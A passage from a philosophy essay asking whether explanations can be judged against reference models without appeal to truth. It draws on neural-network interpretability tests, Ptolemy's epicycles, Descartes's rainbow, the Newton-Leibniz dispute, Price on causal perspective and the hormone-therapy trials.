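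A standard can also fail to reject any explanation if its users are free to choose how to translate between the explanation and the system. Suppose a random network maps each of the four possible pairs of bits to a different internal number. If we translate two of those numbers as "the bits are the same" and the other two as "the bits are different", we can claim that the network computes exclusive or. With another translation, we can claim that it computes "and". The network only keeps the four pairs distinct, and we compute the function ourselves when we translate.

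Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem extends to tests that use interventions. In these tests, researchers run a network on one input, replace some of its internal values with values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm implies. If any translation is allowed, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with random weights on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models could not do the task, yet with a flexible enough translation they matched an algorithm for it 100 per cent of the time. Kitcher and Salmon had made the same complaint about unrestricted relevance relations.

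Permitting only simple translations, such as linear ones, would make it harder to fit an explanation to the random networks, but it would also reject a correct explanation if the network stores information in a more complicated form. Choosing which translations to permit therefore requires some independent knowledge of how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a translation's simplicity against its accuracy without such knowledge.

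Researchers also have to choose what the standard should be able to reject. One option is a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests shuffling the data's labels or using a partly trained network, and notes that each comparison answers a different question. Suppose a researcher takes the two correlated normal variables, fits a reference model in which X causes Y, and gets an effect of 0.8. If she shuffles the values of Y among the cases, the effect falls to about 0, so her standard can reject noise. But she also gets 0.8 from data in which Y causes X, so unless she sets X herself, her standard can't reject that rival model, which is the one she needs to exclude.

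## Whether a relative standard needs the truth after all

A researcher who wants her standard to reject the model in which Y causes X presumably cares which variable really causes the other. Anyone who judges explanations by a reference model therefore faces a dilemma about what makes one reference better than another. If a reference is better because it is closer to the real causes, then the standard is truth, and the reference is only a way of estimating it. If a reference is better because it is useful or because experts agree on it, then an explanation can match an excellent reference and still be wrong, as happened with the stress theory of ulcers.

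Reference models can still be valuable if they are good because they are close to the real causes. A map is good because it matches the ground, and walkers who have never seen the ground still need a map. But in that case, agreement with the reference model no longer *defines* a good explanation.

### Epicycles

Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every 26 months it moves westwards for some ten weeks. In the second century AD, Ptolemy explained this with a model in which the Earth stands still and Mars moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle, the deferent. On the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, Mars moves against the motion of the deferent and appears to go backwards. The University of Oxford's *Modelling retrograde motion* notes that this also explains why planets look brightest when they reverse, since they are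 then closest to us.

The explanation is faultless relative to its model. We can check it with modern figures, taking the Earth's distance from the Sun as one unit. The deferent has a radius of 1.52 and a period of 1.88 years, and the epicycle has a radius of 1 and a period of one year. When Mars is closest, 0.52 units away, the deferent carries it forwards at 2π × 1.52/1.88 = 5.08 units a year, and the epicycle carries it backwards at 2π = 6.28. From Earth, the net backward motion of 1.20 units a year appears as about 0.36 degrees a day, which is roughly what astronomers observe.

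The epicycle model of Mars works because it contains something true. The direction and distance of Mars from the Earth equal its position relative to the Sun minus the Earth's position relative to the Sun. The first position traces a circle of radius 1.52 in 1.88 years, and the second a circle of radius 1 in one year. The epicycle is therefore the Earth's orbit, transferred to Mars. *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (2022) argues that anyone who used ancient geometry to translate a Sun-centred picture into what an observer on Earth sees would naturally arrive at epicycles.

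Most people would still say that epicycles do not explain why Mars goes backwards. A realist says this is because Mars only seems to reverse, as the Earth overtakes it, and isn't circling an empty point in space. She can give Ptolemy some credit, as selective realists do with other discarded theories. *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* describes their view that such a theory succeeded because part of it was right, and that later theories should preserve that part. In Ptolemy's theory, that part is the relative motion of the Earth and Mars.

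A relativist can reply that epicycles explained the planets' apparent reversals by the standards of Ptolemy's time. This accounts for why it was reasonable for his readers to accept them. But by the same reasoning, stress explained ulcers in 1950, and it's hard to see how "explained" differs here from "seemed to explain".

Her better reply is that epicycles fail on questions about interventions. If something stopped the Earth in its orbit and left the other planets alone, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn would go on reversing in Ptolemy's model, where the Earth is already at rest. In the Sun-centred model, none of them would. Nobody can stop the Earth, but people can watch Mars from somewhere else. From a spacecraft that takes longer than the Earth to go round the Sun, the reversals come at different intervals. But in Ptolemy's model, Mars circles a point in space once a year, wherever the observer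 is.

This reply also deals with a harder case. In the 1580s the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed that the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. His model can give the same relative positions of the Sun and planets as the Sun-centred one at every moment, so no sighting of a planet could decide between them. Galileo's discovery that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon, counted against Ptolemy's model but not Tycho's. Stronger evidence that the Earth moves came in the 1720s, when James Bradley found that the stars' apparent positions shift slightly over the year as the Earth changes direction. But long before then, the Sun-centred model and Tycho's already differed on what would end the planets' apparent reversals. Stopping the Earth would end them in the Sun-centred model, whereas in Tycho's the Earth was already still.

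A relativist who replies this way is again relying on truth, because a model fails on an intervention when its prediction differs from what would really happen. But she has not conceded that everything in a good model must be true.

### True answers from false pictures

Juha Saatsi develops this limited concession into a theory in *Realism and Explanatory Perspectives*. Saatsi holds that, for realists, reality determines whether scientists have succeeded in explaining something. But the explanation only has to be right about how the explanandum would differ if other things were different. The picture that supplies this information can be false, so the factivity requirement applies only to part of the explanation.

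His main example is the rainbow. In 1637 René Descartes explained why it appears about 42 degrees from the point opposite the Sun. A ray bends as it enters a raindrop, reflects once inside and bends again as it leaves. If it enters at angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside at angle r, it turns through a total of 180 + 2i − 4r degrees. For water the smallest possible turn is about 138 degrees, and many rays bunch together near it, which makes the sky bright at 180 − 138 = 42 degrees. Descartes also wrongly believed that light arrives instantly, that it passes more easily through water than through air, and that colours come from spinning particles of ether.

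Descartes's geometry still predicts the effects of interventions, such as replacing the water with glass. In glass drops with a refractive index of 1.5, the light turns through at least 157 degrees, so the bow should shrink to a radius of about 23 degrees. The glass beads used in road paint do produce a much smaller bow. Descartes could not have said what bow flattened raindrops would produce. Saatsi calls his explanation shallow for such reasons but counts it as a real advance.

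However, truth doesn't settle which explanation is best. The most complete theory of how a perfectly round drop scatters light gives exact answers, but a computer has to add up thousands of terms to get them. An approximation that combines light rays with waves shows much more clearly what determines the spacing of the faint extra arcs inside some rainbows. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, therefore separates how much true explanatory information an explanation contains from how well people can use it. The true information limits how much anyone can understand from the explanation, but a false, convenient picture may help them get closer to that limit.

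This is the most promising response to the dilemma. Usefulness can guide the choice of model as long as the model's answers to the relevant questions are true. But someone still has to decide which questions are relevant. Ptolemy's model correctly answers "where will Mars be next March?", and Saatsi can deny that this answer is explanatory only by requiring explanatory answers to describe what the explanandum really depends on. He also measures understanding by how many questions a person can answer, "by an appropriate measure", and choosing that measure raises the same problem as choosing the weights in a score.

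### Newton and Leibniz

The two sides of a dispute may not even agree on what an explanation has to contain. In 1687 Isaac Newton derived the planets' orbits from a force that pulls every body towards every other and weakens with the square of the distance. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted the mathematical rule but denied that gravitation explained the orbits, because Newton had not shown how the Sun could act on a planet across empty space. Leibniz thought a fluid swirling round the Sun carried the planets with it. Newton answered in 1713 that he had been unable to discover the cause of gravity and would not invent one. He said it was enough that gravity exists and acts according to his laws.

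The philosopher Lina Jansson uses this dispute to test causal theories of explanation, which have to account for how two well-informed people can disagree about whether a theory explains anything. On her reading, Newton thought his laws explained the orbits even though he did not know what caused gravity.

The dispute between Newton and Leibniz over gravitation also tests relative standards. Gravitation explains the planets' orbits relative to a model of forces, but not relative to a model in which bodies act only by contact. Both verdicts are correct, which seems to leave the two men nothing to argue about, yet some of their arguments were good. Newton pointed out that comets cross the planets' paths in all directions. The comet of 1682, now called Halley's, goes round the Sun the opposite way to the planets, so a fluid that carried the planets along should have slowed it down. Leibniz pointed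 out that the planets all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, which a swirling fluid would explain and the law of gravitation alone does not.

People who share no complete causal model can still argue from smaller causal claims they share, such as that a moving fluid pushes whatever it meets. Newton and Leibniz treated facts about comets and planets as reasons to accept or reject a model. If a reference model were only a matter of what people find useful, it would be odd for such facts to count against it.

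Newton and Leibniz disagreed partly about which question to answer. Newton could say why the planets move in ellipses rather than some other curve, while Leibniz wanted to know how the Sun moves them at all. Treating explanations as relative to a question describes this part of the dispute well, since an answer to one question need not answer the other. Physicists later found no swirling fluid, but they also gave up Newton's instantaneous attraction for Einstein's theory, in which changes in gravity travel at the speed of light.

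### Claims made from a perspective

Perspectival realists try to show that a claim can depend on a point of view and still be true. Ruyant recounts in *Perspectival realism and norms of scientific representation* that the philosopher Ronald Giere began with colour. The colours we see depend on our eyes, but we can still be wrong about the colour of a tomato. Giere extended this idea to scientific measurement, since an instrument also responds to only some features of the world.

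Michela Massimi applies the idea to whole scientific traditions. According to *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation*, she distinguishes two roles for a perspective. In the first, scientists judge their claims by their own standards, such as accuracy and testability. In the second, scientists working from another perspective can use further evidence to assess whether a claim still meets those standards. A claim that passes only the first test may be false from the other perspective.

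One of her examples is viscosity, which engineers describe with equations for a continuous fluid and physicists explain by molecules that carry momentum from one layer to another. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell was surprised to find that, on the molecular picture, a gas's viscosity should not depend on its density. He and his wife Katherine then measured the viscosity of air at different pressures and found that it hardly changed, so a claim from one perspective had passed a test that people with the other perspective could accept.

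The two approaches to nerve signals have not reached this point, because both sides agree that stimulating a nerve at both ends is a fair test, even though they disagree about what a signal is. On the standard account, a signal is an electrical pulse, and two pulses that meet head-on should cancel each other. On a rival account, a signal is closer to a sound wave in the nerve's membrane, and the pulses should pass through each other. In 2014 supporters of the rival account reported that pulses in the nerves of earthworms and lobsters passed through each other. Another team later repeated the experiment and found that the pulses cancelled.

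Massimi accepts that truth is the aim. She holds that claims made from a perspective are about states of affairs that don't depend on it, and that the perspective supplies the standards for judging them. People with another perspective can therefore criticize those standards, but they can catch a mistake only if they don't share it. In 1600, an astronomer could have assessed "the Earth stands still" from both Ptolemy's perspective and Tycho's, and the claim would have met the standards of both.

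### Causation from an agent's point of view

In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argues that perspective affects causation itself, and that causal concepts depend on the viewpoint of someone deciding what to do. When we deliberate, we take the past as fixed and the future as open, so we look for means in earlier events and ends in later ones. He connects this with entropy, a measure of disorder. Because entropy increases with time, we have memories and records of the past and none of the future.

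Price then imagines creatures in a part of the universe where entropy decreases in the direction we call the future. They would remember what we call the future and deliberate about what we call the past. They would say that B causes A where we say that A causes B. *How do causes depend on us?* (Ismael, 2015) quotes him as saying that their perspective would be "as valid as ours". If he is right, a description of the world that doesn't adopt a particular perspective can't specify which of two events is the cause.

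Physics gives this view some support. *Causation, perspective and agency* recounts Bertrand Russell's argument that the closest things to causes in physics are laws that relate complete states of the world and work equally well in both directions of time. Nancy Cartwright agreed that physics contains no causes, but answered that people need causal information to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones.

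Ismael accepts that such creatures are possible but doubts that they make "cause" a word like "near", whose application changes with the speaker. Students and friends outside philosophy were divided when she put the case to them, and she suggests that ordinary use of the word has never had to settle it. She compares the direction of causation to simultaneity in Einstein's theory, where two events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another moving relative to the first. Simultaneity in this sense doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and each observer can be wrong about it. DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, also rejects Price's argument and holds that human concerns pick out the causal relation but the relation is objective.

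In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) describes his project as explaining why creatures like us came to talk about causes. He no longer wants to say what causation is. Explaining why we talk about causes doesn't provide a standard for judging causal claims, and Price doesn't claim that it does.

Even if Price is right, his view does little to help someone judge explanations without relying on truth. The doctors who blamed ulcers on stress and those who blamed a bacterium all remembered the past and planned for the future, so they shared the same perspective as agents. Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, argues that the truth of causal claims does not vary arbitrarily between agents who share a perspective. Humans can therefore be mistaken in saying that stress causes most ulcers, even if the direction of all causation depends on our being agents.

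Another proposal is to choose the reference model by practical judgment and insist only that agreement with it is objective. Dong (2024), in *The Ontology of Causation*, similarly turns metaphysical questions about causation into practical questions about which causal framework to choose. But epicycles objectively agree with Ptolemy's model, so the proposal needs a reason to reject that model. One practical reason is that the model is good enough for pointing a telescope at Mars but useless for landing a spacecraft there, because it puts Mars in the wrong place. UNLV's *A Simple Epicycle Model* points out that such a model can fit the planet's motion across the sky without getting its position in space right. If both circles were twice as large, every direction would stay the same.

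### Where the dilemma bites

How serious the dilemma is depends on why the true causal model is unavailable. If people could discover it but have not yet, they lose little by admitting that truth is the standard. They can use the best reference they have, look for evidence that would correct it, and accept that an explanation they judge good by it may turn out to be wrong, as the accepted explanation of ulcers did.

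The problem is most serious when the evidence cannot identify the true model, as with the two correlated normal variables when no experiment is possible. Closeness to the truth would distinguish the three models, but nobody can measure it, and how useful each model is for changing Y depends on the same unknown causes. In this case it would be better to claim only what all three models support, that Y tends to be high when X is.

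If people have the true model but cannot follow it, the dilemma hardly matters. Physicists can compute the exact scattering of light from a round drop and check a simpler account against it. They choose among accurate accounts by what they need, and they can still use the exact result to correct those accounts. The same applies to an artificial neural network if researchers judge only explanations of the network itself.

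When no single description is privileged, "closeness to the true causal model" does not refer to anything definite. In the case of the three-switch lamp, neither verdict about the first switch has to be closer to the truth than the other. But a reference model that wrongly predicts what happens when someone moves a switch is bad under either description. The truth therefore rules out some reference models but still leaves more than one to choose from.

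### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence would be explanations that a well-regarded reference ranks highly but that fail under new interventions. Hormone therapy after the menopause is a well-known case. In a long-running survey of American nurses, women who took hormones after the menopause had about 40 per cent less heart disease than those who did not. Doctors knew that oestrogen improves cholesterol levels, so the explanation that hormones reduced heart disease agreed with both the data and the accepted causal model. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported on a trial that had randomly assigned about 16,600 women to a combination of hormones or a placebo. There were 37 cases of coronary heart disease a year per 10,000 women on hormones, compared with 30 per 10,000 on the placebo.

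The women in the trial started treatment at an older average age than those in the survey, and later studies suggest that this matters, so the trial does not prove that the hormones did nothing for the nurses. It did show that an explanation can agree with a respected reference and still poorly predict what happens when someone acts on it. Someone who judges explanations by accepted belief should be able to say why a trial gave doctors a better reason to change their minds than another survey would have. The obvious reason is that the trial showed what happens when someone intervenes.

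Evidence could also favour the relativist. Researchers could take systems they can test, such as neural networks, and choose some reference models for convenience or popularity and others for accuracy about interventions. They could rank the same explanations by each model, then test the explanations on interventions that weren't used to choose the models. If the convenient or popular models identified the successful explanations as reliably as the accurate models did, there would be little practical need to ask which model was closest to the truth.

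Such a test would still measure success by what the system actually did. A more determined relativist could reject this standard too, and say that an explanation fails only relative to some further reference. No experiment could then count for or against her view.
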